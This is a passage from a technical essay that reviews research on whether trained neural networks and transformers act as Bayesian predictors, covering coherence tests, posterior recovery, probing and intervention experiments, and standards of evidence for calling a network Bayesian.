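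*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests a more basic kind of coherence. It checks whether the probabilities that models give for future events allow Dutch books, which are sets of bets that someone with those probabilities would accept but that lose money whatever happens. If a model gives an event 60% and its opposite 50%, someone with those probabilities would pay 1.10 for two bets that together always return 1. The paper treats coherence as a precondition for interpreting a model's answers as a posterior, since inconsistent probabilities can't be compared meaningfully with a Bayesian's.

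### Learning which action is best

The same tests work for networks that choose actions. In a *bandit* problem, a player repeatedly picks one of several arms, each with an unknown average reward. A Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) trains on records of past choices and rewards, with the truly best arm as the correct answer. By the argument of the first section, the log loss is lowest when the network gives each arm the posterior probability that it is the best. Choosing arms at random with these probabilities is a Bayesian strategy called Thompson sampling.

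In October 2026, Chen, Du and colleagues tested in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* whether trained networks respond only to the information that determines the posterior. In the simplest bandits, that information is how often the player has tried each arm and the total reward from it. The researchers altered records without changing these counts or totals, either by sorting the entries by reward or by replacing an arm's rewards with its average plus noise that cancels out. Using 5,000 problems at each setting, they tested whether the alteration changed the network's average probability for any arm. It did in every test, with p-values from 0.0002 down to less than 10⁻³⁰⁰.

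Such p-values give very little information about the size of the effect. If an alteration shifted a probability by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002 between problems, 5,000 problems would give a p-value below 10⁻²⁷⁰. The altered records are also extremely unusual, as training will practically never include hundreds of rewards in ascending order. Randomly shuffled records would be a fairer test, but the average change is zero by symmetry even for a network that is very sensitive to order. Averaging the absolute changes would avoid that problem and show how large they are.

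The martingale test requires a network that generates rewards as well as actions, so Chen and colleagues built two variants. DPT′ predicts the best arm together with a reward from that arm, and GDPT predicts the next action and reward in records of Thompson sampling. DPT′ failed every test, and GDPT failed all but two, which had p-values of 0.099 and 0.094.

The result for DPT′ is hard to interpret, because an exact Bayesian predictor trained in the same way would also fail. Suppose one arm pays out with probability 0.2 or 0.8, equally likely, and the other is known to pay out with probability 0.5. Each arm then has a 50% chance of being the best. When DPT′ generates a try of the first arm, it also generates a reward as if that arm were the best, so it generates a success 80% of the time. A success raises the probability that this arm is best to 0.8 and a failure lowers it to 0.2, for an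 average of 0.68. Half of the continuations try the other arm and leave the probability at 0.5, so the overall average is 0.59 instead of the initial 0.5. GDPT predicts ordinary rewards and doesn't have this problem, so its failures are better evidence, although they come from a single starting record for each type of bandit and each way of collecting data.

GDPT earned rewards close to those of Thompson sampling on bandits with normally distributed payoffs, even though its action probabilities differed and it failed the tests. Making good decisions therefore does not prove that a network samples from the posterior. Chen and colleagues also rebuilt DPT and DPT′ so that the order of entries in a record could not affect their output. Sorting therefore made no difference, but replacing the rewards still changed the networks' probabilities, and DPT′ still failed the martingale test.

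## Recovering the prior and posterior a network holds

Coherence tests can't show which prior a network's predictions imply. Comparing the predictions with the Bayesian reference may not show it either, because different posteriors often give the same prediction.

Aswadi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a regression that has two unknown coefficients. The prompt contains one observation, with inputs (1, 1) and output 1, so the coefficients should add up to about 1. Under a Gaussian prior, the posterior is an elongated hump centred on (0.5, 0.5). Under a *spike-and-slab* prior, each coefficient has a good chance of being practically zero, so the posterior is concentrated near (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its mean is also (0.5, 0.5), so the two posteriors give the same mean prediction for every new input, and squared error can't be used to distinguish them. Their full predictive distributions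 differ, however. At the input (1, −1), both distributions have mean 0, but the one under the Gaussian prior has one hump and the one under the spike-and-slab prior has two.

Comparing full predictive distributions isn't always enough to recover the prior or posterior if the prompts are short. For example, a uniform prior on a coin's bias has the same average bias, squared bias and cubed bias as a prior that gives equal probability to biases of 0.211 and 0.789. These three averages fully determine the predictions for the first three tosses, so both priors give the same ones. After one head, both give another head a probability of 2/3, although one posterior covers every bias and the other covers only two. The predictions first differ on the fourth toss. After three heads, the probability of another head is 0.800 under the uniform prior and 0.778 under the two-point prior.

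### What a long continuation reveals

De Finetti's theorem, used in the previous section to test coherence, also shows when this ambiguity disappears. If the order of observations never affects the probability a predictor assigns to a sequence, it assigns the same probabilities as a process that draws a hidden parameter from a fixed distribution and then draws each observation independently using that parameter. For coin flips, the parameter is the long-run fraction of heads. By the theorem, this distribution is unique, and it is the predictor's prior.

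A predictor can generate samples from its own prior. For example, the coin rule for a uniform prior forecasts heads with probability $(n_1+1)/(n+2)$ after $n_1$ heads in $n$ tosses. Starting with no tosses, the rule can generate a sequence in which each toss lands heads with the probability it has just forecast. An early head raises the chance of more heads, so the fraction of heads settles at a different value in each run. After $N$ tosses, every number of heads from 0 to $N$ is equally likely. Over many long runs, the fractions are therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is the uniform prior, even though the rule has no explicit parameter for the coin's bias.

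*Predictive Monte Carlo*, a technique from Bayesian statistics that Aswadi and colleagues applied to trained transformers, does the same with a network:

1. Give the network a prompt, draw the next observation from its predicted distribution, and add that observation to the prompt. Continue for a few hundred steps.
2. Estimate the hidden parameter from the completed sequence, including the original prompt.
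3. Start again from the same prompt, many times over. The estimates are approximate samples from the network's *implicit posterior*. If the prompt is empty, they are samples from its implicit prior.

For the coin prompt with 5 ones in 32 tosses, the exact posterior is Beta(6, 28). The researchers ran 1,000 continuations of 450 tosses each, and the estimates followed this distribution closely. Estimates from an empty prompt were close to uniform. Stopping after 450 tosses has little effect here, since an exact predictor's estimates would have a standard deviation of 0.062, compared with 0.064 for the posterior.

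The method uses only the network's predictions, so it can't find anything that those predictions don't contain, although Aswadi and colleagues present it as a move from comparing predictions to comparing beliefs about the task. It adds longer prompts, on which priors that agree at first lead to different predictions, and it gives the result as a distribution over parameters.

The method also needs a network that outputs probabilities to sample from. For regression, the researchers therefore had the network predict probabilities for 256 bins between −10 and 10 instead of a single number.

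### Three task families

| Task family | Hidden parameters | Estimate from the completed sequence | Prompt | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urn with 12 colours | Proportions of the colours | Observed proportions | 16 balls | 239 balls |
| Linear regression | 8 coefficients | Least squares | 8 pairs | 56 pairs |
| Markov chain with 10 states | Table of 100 transition probabilities | Transition counts, with one added to each | 8 states | 400 states |

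In regression, the experimenters draw each new input and the network supplies the output. Markov chains need a different theorem, because the order of their states matters. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved the equivalent result for sequences whose probability depends only on the first state and on how often each transition occurs, provided that every state keeps recurring.

As in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, each network trained on a fixed list of tasks. There are thus two references, the posterior under the finite task prior and the posterior under the generating prior. To compare them with the network's samples, Aswadi and colleagues used the squared *energy distance*,

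$$2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert U-V\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert U-U'\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert V-V'\rVert ,$$

where U and U′ are independent samples from the network and V and V′ are independent samples from the reference. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If the reference puts half its probability on a bias of 0.2 and half on 0.8, while every sample from the network is 0.5, the means agree but the energy distance is 0.6 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.3. The second measure, the *sliced Wasserstein distance*, projects both sets of samples onto a random line, sorts them, and averages the gaps between values of the same rank. The researchers averaged it over 100 lines.

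When the training list was short (eight urns, eight regression vectors or four chains), the network's implicit prior matched that list. After a prompt from a listed task, its implicit posterior matched the one computed from the finite task prior. With longer lists, the implicit posterior moved towards the posterior under the generating prior, so the task-diversity threshold appears in posteriors too. Transient generalisation also appears in posteriors.

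The match was looser for Markov chains. The researchers suggest that a table with 90 free probabilities is a lot for a network of about 100,000 parameters, and they note that their reference ignores the information in the first state. The estimator probably also contributes. In 400 steps the chain visits each of the ten states about 40 times, so adding one to all ten counts in a row pulls the estimate a fifth of the way towards equal probabilities. This distortion would appear even if the network were exact. Least squares has a milder form of this problem, since 64 noisy pairs leave an error of about 0.07 in each coefficient. Even if a network had learned its list perfectly, the estimates would scatter slightly around each listed vector.

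For the urns, the two kinds of comparison disagreed. On prompts of 16 balls, the distance between posteriors showed a switch from one reference to the other as the list grew, but the distance between predictions did not. Aswadi and colleagues explain that the network predicts more like the finite-list predictor early in a sequence. If the network follows one prior early on and another later, however, it has no single prior to recover. By the martingale property, the average of the implicit posterior should equal the network's next prediction, but the samples also depend on how the network predicts up to 239 balls later. Comparing the average of the samples with the network's immediate prediction would take little computation and would help check for this problem.

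### When the samples match nothing

When the regression network trained on eight vectors received prompts from other vectors, its samples matched neither reference posterior. The network may follow some third rule on such prompts, or its predictions there may violate the conditions of de Finetti's theorem, in which case the samples don't come from any posterior. Aswadi and colleagues say they don't know which explanation is true.

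No trained network is likely to be exactly exchangeable, but statisticians have found weaker conditions under which long continuations still converge. Roughly, any expected drift in the forecasts must shrink to zero as the sequence grows. Aswadi and colleagues did not verify these conditions for their networks, and they say that no computationally practical test exists. Attempts to test one condition on TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from small data tables, needed so much sampling that the results are still inconclusive. Aswadi and colleagues argue that matching a known reference is enough to validate the samples. I think that is right, but it applies only when the reference is already known.

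Forecasts can also settle down without coming from a prior. The forecaster from the previous section who moves a tenth of the way towards each outcome has no expected drift, so this forecaster meets all the weaker conditions. But the forecasts stop moving only when they reach 0 or 1. Starting from 0.5, half of the continuations end in unbroken heads and half in unbroken tails, so the recovered "prior" contains only two-headed and two-tailed coins. A Bayesian with that prior would be certain after one toss, whereas this forecaster moves only from 0.5 to 0.55 after heads. An experimenter can detect the contradiction without any reference by applying Bayes' rule to the recovered prior and comparing the result with the recovered posterior.

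### Mapping one machine onto another

Predictive Monte Carlo treats the network as a black box. Other researchers have looked for the posterior in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

In 2020, Mikulik and colleagues compared the internal states of recurrent networks they had trained on ten prediction tasks and four bandits with the states of exact Bayesian solutions. An exact Bayesian predictor for coin tosses keeps a pair of counts as its state, updates them after each toss, and uses a formula to turn them into a forecast. A recurrent network also has a state, an update and an output. In computer science, one machine *simulates* another if some map between their states preserves both the updates and the outputs, and two machines that simulate each other are computationally equivalent.

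To test this approximately, the researchers ran both machines on the same 500 episodes of 20 steps. They reduced the network's 64 or 512 state variables to the directions with the most variation, keeping as many as the Bayesian state has dimensions. They then trained a small additional network to map one machine's states to the other's. On 500 new episodes, they measured the *state distance*, which is the error of the mapped states, and the *output distance*, which is the difference between the original machine's output and the other machine's output from the mapped state. They repeated the mapping and both measurements in the other direction.

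Both distances were close to zero in almost all tasks when the network was mapped to the Bayesian predictor, but the output distance was often noticeable in the other direction. The researchers suspect that the networks store more information than they need, such as the order of the tosses.

A single untrained unit shows how this can happen. Suppose its state starts at 0, halves at each flip, and then goes up by 1 if that flip is a head. After head, tail, head the state is 1.25, and after tail, head, head it is 1.5. Every history leads to a different number, so a flexible enough map can recover the count of heads from the state. No map can recover the state from the count, because a count of two heads would have to map to both 1.25 and 1.5.

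The same example explains why networks with random weights often had a state distance about as low as that of trained ones, especially in the bandit tasks. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large random network gives nearly every history its own state. A low state distance therefore means little until the experimenter compares it with that of an untrained network of the same design, measured with the same kind of map. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), a benchmark for claims about the states inside transformers, includes such a comparison.

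The output distance from network to Bayesian is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it has to be small if the counts are recoverable from the state and the network's forecasts already match the reference's. The reverse direction, from Bayesian to network, provides new information. For this test, the researchers built a network state from the Bayesian counts, filled in the remaining dimensions with their average values, put the result into the network and read off its forecast. A failure on this test is still ambiguous, because a state padded with averages may be unlike any that the network reaches by itself.

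### Good decisions without compact beliefs

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) reused the method on six classes of decision task. In one, the agent must choose between two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and can give up some reward to listen for clues first. They compared a standard recurrent agent, trained only on rewards, with one whose recurrent part learned to predict the next observation and reward. Both agents had a narrow layer after the recurrent one.

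On a two-armed bandit, both agents earned close to the optimal reward. Mapping Bayesian states to the narrow layer gave a state distance of 0.054 for the standard agent and 0.008 for the predictive one, so a narrow layer was not sufficient to produce a compact, Bayesian-looking state. In the recurrent layer, however, the standard agent had the lower distance, 0.11 compared with 0.21, so the ranking depends on the layer. Kuo and colleagues also found that untrained recurrent layers scored well when network states were mapped to Bayesian states, and they conclude that decoding alone is not enough.

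The predictive agents performed better when the task changed. Both kinds of agent trained on a task with a moving tiger and clues that were right 70% of the time. When the clues were right 80% of the time instead, the predictive agent's average return was −15.9 and the standard agent's was −25.6. Kuo and colleagues attribute the difference to the predictive agent's better representation, but the agents also had different training objectives, which could have helped in other ways.

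Failing to map Bayesian states back to the network's states isn't by itself evidence against Bayesian prediction. A network can keep unneeded information about the order of coin flips, distinguishing head-tail-head from tail-head-head, and still make the same, exact forecast after both.

### Probes for beliefs about hidden states

A simpler map from a network's activations to a posterior is less likely to perform the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used *linear probes*, which are ordinary linear regressions from activations, to predict the exact posterior over the states of a hidden Markov model. The activations came from the transformer's residual stream, the list of numbers at each position that every layer reads and adds to.

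Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. Each possible posterior is a point in a triangle, and the points that occur form a fractal. A probe on the 64 activations of the final layer reproduced this fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

Shai and colleagues ran several controls. A probe fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the posteriors among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the probe couldn't produce the fractal from arbitrary data. The error also fell steadily over training, which at least partly addresses the reservoir effect.

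Those controls do not rule out a simpler explanation for Mess3. With the parameters used, the difference between each next symbol's probability and 1/3 is about 0.66 times the difference between the matching hidden state's probability and 1/3. One can therefore calculate the posterior from the correct prediction, so any network contains this information just by predicting well.

The second process avoids this problem. It repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ, and the observer must infer where each group of three begins. Many of the 36 possible posteriors give the same prediction for the next bit. No single layer represented the posteriors well, but a probe on all the layers together recovered them well. Distances between the decoded points tracked distances between the exact posteriors with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit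 predictions. This is better evidence that the network keeps information that is useful only for later predictions.

A failed probe would not have proved that the network lacked the posterior. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer, with weights set by hand, that solves this task perfectly without representing the posterior linearly. They also acknowledge that they did not directly test whether their network uses its representation to perform Bayesian updates.

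### Changing the belief

Decoding shows that information is present in the activations. To find out whether the network uses it, an experimenter has to change the encoded information and see whether the predictions change as Bayes' rule implies. If a coin's probability of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, and the network's activations encode a probability of 0.8 for the higher value, its forecast for heads should be 0.68. Changing the encoded probability to 0.2 should lower the forecast to 0.32.

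Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran such a test on the Mess3 network that Shai and colleagues had trained. They shifted the activations until the probe gave a chosen posterior, then compared the network's prediction with the one that posterior implies. The table compares three ways of choosing the directions for these shifts.

| Method of choosing directions | Decoding error | Error after the intervention | Variance of activations |
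|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 |
| Direct search for effective interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 |

The probe that decoded best was useless for intervening. The reason lies in the weight that a regression gives each independent direction of the activations, which is

$$\frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance}+\lambda/n},$$

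where λ is the ridge penalty and n is the number of samples. Suppose that one direction has variance 5 and covariance 1, while another has a variance and a covariance of only 10⁻⁸. Without a penalty, the first gets a weight of 0.2 and the second a weight of 1. If λ/n is 0.001, the second weight drops to 0.00001 and the first barely changes. A probe that relies on the nearly silent direction needs only a minute shift in activations to report a new posterior, and so minute a shift hardly affects the output.

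The successful interventions show that the network's output depends on directions that encode the posterior. But Emneby and colleagues intervened just before the output layer, where the activations affect only the next prediction. Since the prediction in Mess3 is nearly equivalent to the posterior, the result provides little information about how the network forms or updates its posterior.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on sequences produced by two interacting processes, each with its own hidden state. They replaced the encoded belief about one process with the belief that a different sequence would have produced, and left the other belief unchanged. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and the Bayesian prediction for the new pair of beliefs. Mixing the old and new beliefs gave intermediate predictions,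 which is evidence against the network having only memorised an output for each belief. However, such edits did not work for every process.

Researchers have run similar experiments on pretrained language models prompted with sequences from hidden Markov models. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that replacing the encoded belief in Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, typically moved its predictions towards the new belief and away from the original one. Inserting a random belief had no such effect. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) fits a separate probe for each candidate algorithm, transfers the decoded activations from one sequence to another, and checks whether the model's output agrees with that algorithm's prediction. This test could distinguish a Bayesian method from a near-equivalent algorithm even when both algorithms' predictions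 can be decoded from the same activations, a case where decoding alone can't distinguish them.

A test of updating would have to follow the network for longer. In the coin example, one more head should raise the inserted probability from 0.2 to 0.5 and the forecast for heads from 0.32 to 0.50. Without the edit, the forecast after that head would be 0.76. A recurrent network suits this test because its state is the only link between past and future. A transformer can attend to the original tosses and undo the edit, so a return to 0.76 would not prove that it does not use the encoded belief. Predictive Monte Carlo could extend the test by sampling continuations after the edit and checking whether they imply the inserted posterior. Aswadi and colleagues do not establish how their samples relate to the beliefs that probes find.

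## How much agreement warrants the word Bayesian

A network can match the exact Bayesian forecast on ordinary prompts, depart from it on longer ones, and contain a decodable posterior that has no effect on its output. Whether to call such a network Bayesian depends on the meaning of the word, which researchers use for at least five claims, each needing its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What may still go wrong |
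|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal loss | Average loss close to the reference's on fresh sequences from the task prior | Poor predictions at some prompt lengths |
| Matching predictions on the task prior | A small distance from the reference at every prompt length and for every common kind of prompt | Poor predictions on rare prompts |
| Matching predictions on other prompts | The same comparison on rare, altered or longer prompts | A mechanism unlike Bayesian updating |
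| Coherence with some prior | Forecasts that pass tests such as order invariance | The wrong prior |
| A posterior inside the network | A decodable posterior, and later predictions that change correctly when the experimenter changes it | The wrong prior, or poor predictions |

The last two claims can hold when the first two fail. Suppose the coins' biases are drawn from the uniform prior, but a network updates perfectly from a Beta(10, 10) prior, which favours nearly fair coins. Its forecasts are coherent, and it may well encode an exact posterior. After ten heads, though, it assigns another head a probability of 20/30, or 0.67, while the reference assigns 0.92. The divergence on this prompt is 0.25 bits.

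Matching predictions at the training length also doesn't guarantee a match beyond it. Agarwal and colleagues trained a version of their hidden Markov transformer with no attention in its top two layers. Over the training length of 20 predictions, its average entropy error was 0.0016 bits, which looks like a match. Over 30 predictions, the average error was 0.56 bits, which implies an average of about 1.7 bits at steps 21 to 30. That is a large error, since the entropy of a prediction over five symbols can't exceed 2.32 bits.

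### The usual argument, premise by premise

The case for calling a trained network Bayesian often runs as follows:

1. The expected log loss has a unique minimiser.
2. That minimiser is the Bayesian posterior predictive distribution.
3. The trained network's loss is close to the minimum.
4. Therefore the network is approximately Bayesian.

The minimiser is a unique function of the prompt, but only on prompts that the sampling program can produce. Many different algorithms compute that same function.

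The loss minimiser is Bayesian with respect to the prior that training sampled. When training reuses a fixed list of tasks, that prior is the finite task prior. The third premise was therefore false with respect to the finite task prior for the networks that came closer to ridge regression, even though their predictions were nearly Bayesian under the generating prior.

With an exact reference and fresh test sequences, an experimenter can check the third premise directly. If it holds, the average divergence from the reference is small, and Markov's inequality limits how often the divergence can be large. If the average is 0.001 bits, prompts with a divergence above 0.1 bits have a total probability of at most 1%. But prompts with a total probability of one in 10,000 could still diverge by 10 bits each.

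Such errors can add very little to the average loss. For example, if each coin has a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, a prompt of 32 tosses contains exactly 16 heads about once in 9,000 sequences, and the reference then predicts 0.5. A network that predicted 0.2 on all these prompts would have a divergence of 0.32 bits on each, which would add only 0.00004 bits to its average loss at that length. Training would hardly penalise the mistake, and an average over ordinary test sequences would hardly reveal it.

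The premises therefore support a conclusion about average agreement on likely prompts, but not about rare prompts or mechanism. In the permutation task, for example, the rule that crosses off used symbols computes the optimal function without needing a distribution over permutations.

Agreement on unlikely prompts must be tested separately, and some networks pass such tests. Müller and colleagues trained a transformer on sine curves and straight lines, but never on a sum of the two. When the prompt contains points from a gently sloping sine curve, the exact posterior mixes sines with lines, so its average prediction can both slope and oscillate. The transformer's prediction did the same. Müller and colleagues note that other researchers had thought such generalisation impossible.

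Accuracy is the wrong criterion on such prompts because the exact Bayesian forecast can itself be inaccurate. In another example from the same paper, the coin is fair, but the prior allows only biases of 0.3 and 0.6, with equal probability. The forecast starts at 0.45 and approaches 0.6 as tosses accumulate, so it ends up farther from the true value of 0.5 than it began. A network that became less accurate in the same way would be behaving like the exact Bayesian forecast.

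### A threshold needs a scale

Papers often describe a network as Bayesian because its distance from the reference is small, say below 0.01 bits. The coin prompt with 5 ones in 32 tosses shows why a number like this means little on its own. The reference for a uniform prior predicts 6/34, or 0.176, and the raw frequency is 5/32, or 0.156. The divergence between them is

$$\frac{6}{34}\log_2\frac{6/34}{5/32}+\frac{28}{34}\log_2\frac{28/34}{27/32}\approx 0.002\text{ bits}.$$

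Any forecast between about 0.135 and 0.224 is within 0.01 bits of the reference. A network could ignore the prior and still pass by a wide margin.

A better measure compares the network's error with the difference it is supposed to resolve. Let D be the chosen measure of distance, and define the *resolution ratio* as

$$R=\frac{D(\text{reference},\ \text{network})}{D(\text{reference},\ \text{nearest rival})},$$

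with both distances taken on the same prompts. At 0.01 bits, the coin network has a ratio of about 4.6, so its distance from the reference is several times the distance that separates the reference from the raw frequency.

The limit on R depends on the measure. For total variation or a root-mean-square difference, R below ½ guarantees that the network is closer to the reference than to the rival. For squared differences the limit is ¼, and this holds approximately for KL divergence when the predictions are close together, because KL then behaves like a squared distance. In the coin example, a quarter of the distance is about 0.0005 bits. These limits are a minimum standard, since a network just inside them is almost halfway to the rival.

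The ratio clearly separates networks in Feder and Urbanke's secret-code experiment. The natural rival is the Bayesian predictor that ignores the hidden pairs. After 1,024 symbols, its loss is 0.086 bits per symbol higher than the reference's. The table shows two training runs for each depth.

| Layers | Excess loss over the reference (bits) | Resolution ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.105 / 0.096 | 1.2 / 1.1 |
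| 4 | 0.069 / 0.018 | 0.80 / 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.002 / 0.002 | 0.03 / 0.02 |

Only the eight-layer networks differ from the rival by a wide margin. The ratios apply to prompts of this length, and the same networks had a larger gap at 256 symbols.

Averaging over prompts can make the ratio misleading. After 32 tails in a row, the raw frequency gives heads a probability of zero, while the reference gives 1/34. The rival's divergence on that prompt is infinite, and so is its average over all prompts. Every network with a finite average divergence would then have a ratio of zero, however poorly it used its prior. Computing the ratio separately for different kinds of prompt is safer.

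The result also depends on which alternative predictors the experimenter considers. A predictor that adds ½ to each count instead of 1 gives 5.5/33, or 0.167, on the coin prompt. Its divergence from the reference is 0.0005 bits, less than a quarter of the raw frequency's. This predictor is also exactly Bayesian, with a Beta(½, ½) prior.

Long sequences don't help much in telling these two priors apart. However many tosses there are, the total expected divergence between two Bayesian predictors can't exceed the divergence between their priors, which is 0.209 bits here. Over 256 tosses, that is less than 0.001 bits per toss. A network within 0.001 bits per toss of the reference could therefore be following either prior.

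Sometimes no threshold can show which procedure a network is using. On the permutation task, the distance between the reference and the exclusion rule is zero, so the ratio is undefined and even a network that matches the reference perfectly could be using either procedure.

### Finding no difference is not enough

Measured distances have sampling error, so researchers often test whether the network differs from the reference at all, and report a match if the confidence interval includes zero. Small experiments are more likely to pass this test because their intervals tend to be wider.

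*Equivalence testing* reverses the burden of proof. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would count as agreement. The null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least that large. If the upper 95% confidence limit on the gap is below the margin, the experimenter can claim equivalence.

Suppose the margin is 0.005 bits. One network has an estimated gap of 0.003 bits with a standard error of 0.004. Its gap is not significantly different from zero, but the upper limit is 0.0096 bits, so the experiment has not shown agreement. Another network has an estimated gap of 0.001 bits with a standard error of 0.0002. Its gap is significantly different from zero, but the upper limit is 0.0013 bits, so this network passes, although the ordinary test against zero would have favoured the first one.

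The experimenter has to set the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards anyone can choose one just above the upper limit. A quarter of the reference's distance from its nearest rival is a reasonable choice, and the experimenter can calculate it before training any network.

When the test prompts don't come from the task prior, the loss gap can be negative, so the whole interval has to lie between minus and plus the margin. Even then, two predictors with equal losses may make different predictions, as in the regression example, where least squares and the reference had the same error at a slope of 1.5. A claim about matching predictions should therefore apply the margin to the distance between the predictions.

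Feder and Urbanke's experiment with changing transition tables gives the weaker kind of result, a failure to detect a difference. Their 95% bands for the difference between the transformer and the reference include zero at all 14 times they tested after the change, in both settings. How strongly this supports agreement depends on how narrow the bands are.

Another of their results can be read as a bound on the transformer's excess loss over the reference. In the test with new symbols, they scored the prediction made just after a symbol first appeared. In the shared-base source with L = 8 and 64 symbols in the prompt, the transformer's loss was 0.012 ± 0.011 bits above the reference's, and the count-based predictor's was 0.211 ± 0.049 bits above it. The upper limit on the transformer's excess loss is about 0.030 bits, a seventh of the estimate for the count-based predictor. If they had set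 a margin of 0.05 bits in advance, they could have claimed equivalent loss in this setting.

### Nearly every sensible rule is Bayesian for some prior

A more basic problem is that the add-half predictor is an alternative to the reference but no less Bayesian. A classical theorem in statistics shows that this is normal.

Maloney and Zhang (2010), in *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action*, explain the idea with a detection task. An observer measures a signal strength x, which has a normal distribution with variance 1. The mean is 1 if a signal is present and 0 if it is absent. The observer must answer "present" or "absent" and earns one point for a correct answer.

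Answering "present" whenever x exceeds 0.5 is right 69% of the time in either state. The opposite rule is right only 31% of the time in either state, so the first rule *dominates* it. A rule that no other rule dominates is *admissible*. Always answering "present" is admissible too, since no rule does better when there is a signal. Maloney and Zhang point out that, in this task, a rule is admissible if and only if it has the highest expected gain under some prior probability of a signal.

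Abraham Wald's *complete class theorem* extends the first half of this result. If there are finitely many possible states of the world and the decision-maker may choose between rules at random, then every admissible rule minimises expected loss under some prior. If the set of achievable expected losses is also closed and bounded below, then for every rule there is an admissible one that does at least as well in every state.

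The proof is geometric. Each rule is a point whose coordinates are its expected losses in each state. Choosing randomly between two rules can achieve any point on the line segment between them, so the set of achievable points is convex. No achievable point is lower than an admissible one in every coordinate, so a flat surface can pass through the admissible point with the whole set on one side. The direction perpendicular to this surface gives each state a non-negative weight, and these weights, scaled to add up to 1, are the prior.

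With infinitely many states, such as every possible bias of a coin, the theorem needs further conditions. Typically the set of states must be compact and expected losses must vary continuously with the state. Without these conditions, some admissible rules are only limits of Bayesian rules.

Even the raw frequency is a limit of Bayesian forecasts. Under a Beta(ε, ε) prior, the forecast after 5 ones in 32 tosses is (5 + ε)/(32 + 2ε), which approaches 5/32 as ε shrinks and is already 0.1565 at ε = 0.01. The coin comparison is therefore a comparison between priors. A network's agreement with 6/34 and not with 5/32 is evidence for the uniform prior over one that puts most of its weight on coins that almost always land on the same side.

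Calling a network Bayesian rules out very little unless you also name the prior. The claim that it is coherent rules out more, because coherence requires a single prior for all prompt lengths. Wald's theorem applies to one decision problem at a time, so a network could act on one prior after 10 tosses and another after 20, and each forecast would be Bayesian by itself. Such a network is incoherent and can fail order and martingale tests.

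### Function or mechanism

Agarwal and colleagues hold that a model can be called Bayesian if its input-output behavior agrees with the exact posterior. They call a model "functionally Bayesian" if it has the correct posterior entropy at every position, and they also check the full distributions. This definition is testable, treats all architectures alike, and covers everything that matters to someone who only needs good forecasts on similar prompts.

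Their evidence from the network's internals is weaker. Removing any single layer of the permutation transformer raised its entropy error more than tenfold. Late in training, the attention outputs lay along a smooth curve ordered by the posterior's entropy. But for a new input, that entropy depends only on how many outputs remain unused. A network using the exclusion rule would also have to represent that number, so the curve is equally good evidence for both procedures.

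Feder and Urbanke treat the Bayesian predictor as an optimal reference that can be tested numerically, without assuming that the network works the same way. This position requires less evidence, and it still allowed them to make the advance predictions described earlier. It also makes failures informative, because the gap in bits measures how much of the available information a network leaves unused.

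A Bayesian forecast can be split into two steps, summarizing the prompt and applying a fixed map from that summary to a forecast. For coins, the summary is the counts of heads and tails, and the map is the add-one rule. Attention could collect the counts, and the network's other layers could learn the map. The paper presents this mechanism as a hypothesis to test.

If that hypothesis is right, it is unclear whether the network carries a posterior. Given the prior, the counts 5 and 27 contain the same information as the distribution Beta(6, 28). It is reasonable to require that the network keep whatever information determines the posterior, update it with each observation, and use it in later predictions. Requiring the network to store the distribution itself is less reasonable, because that would disqualify an exact coin predictor that keeps only counts.

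Mikulik and colleagues started from a theory that trained networks perform Bayesian updates internally, so they tested whether the network and the reference could simulate each other's states as well as whether their outputs agreed. To compare outputs, they used whole distributions on prediction tasks and total rewards on bandits, where several policies can be equally good. Similar total rewards are evidence only of near-optimal performance.

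The strongest reason to examine a network's internals is that tests can't cover every prompt, and two procedures that agree on all the tested prompts may differ on the next. If a network updates a posterior step by step, there is some reason to expect it to keep doing so on longer prompts. The transformer without late attention had no such procedure, and its errors at the training length gave little indication that it would do worse on longer prompts.

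### The same dispute about people

Psychologists argued about this before machine-learning researchers did. Many psychologists model perception and reasoning by comparing people with an ideal Bayesian. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Bowers and Davis objected that modellers can adjust the prior, the likelihood and the utility function until the model fits the data, and that this makes the models unfalsifiable. They added that Bayesian models rarely predict behaviour better than the alternatives.

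In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied that optimal behaviour is undefined until someone specifies the problem. A Bayesian model is a hypothesis about which problem people are solving, and experiments can refute it. The general Bayesian framework can't be refuted, but they argue that the same is true of every framework for modelling the mind. They would judge a framework by whether it produces useful models.

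They also argue that a match with the optimum doesn't mean that people compute it. For example, humans have about 1,000 kinds of smell receptor and recognise between 1,000 and 10,000 odours, and exact inference over so many variables is intractable. They compare this to bird flight, where aerodynamics explains what a wing has to achieve but doesn't describe its bone and muscle.

Bowers and Davis (2012) replied that modellers in practice treat a successful model as evidence that people are near optimal, whatever they intend. It is easy to make the same unwarranted step with neural networks and conclude that a network performs Bayesian inference because its outputs match the optimum.

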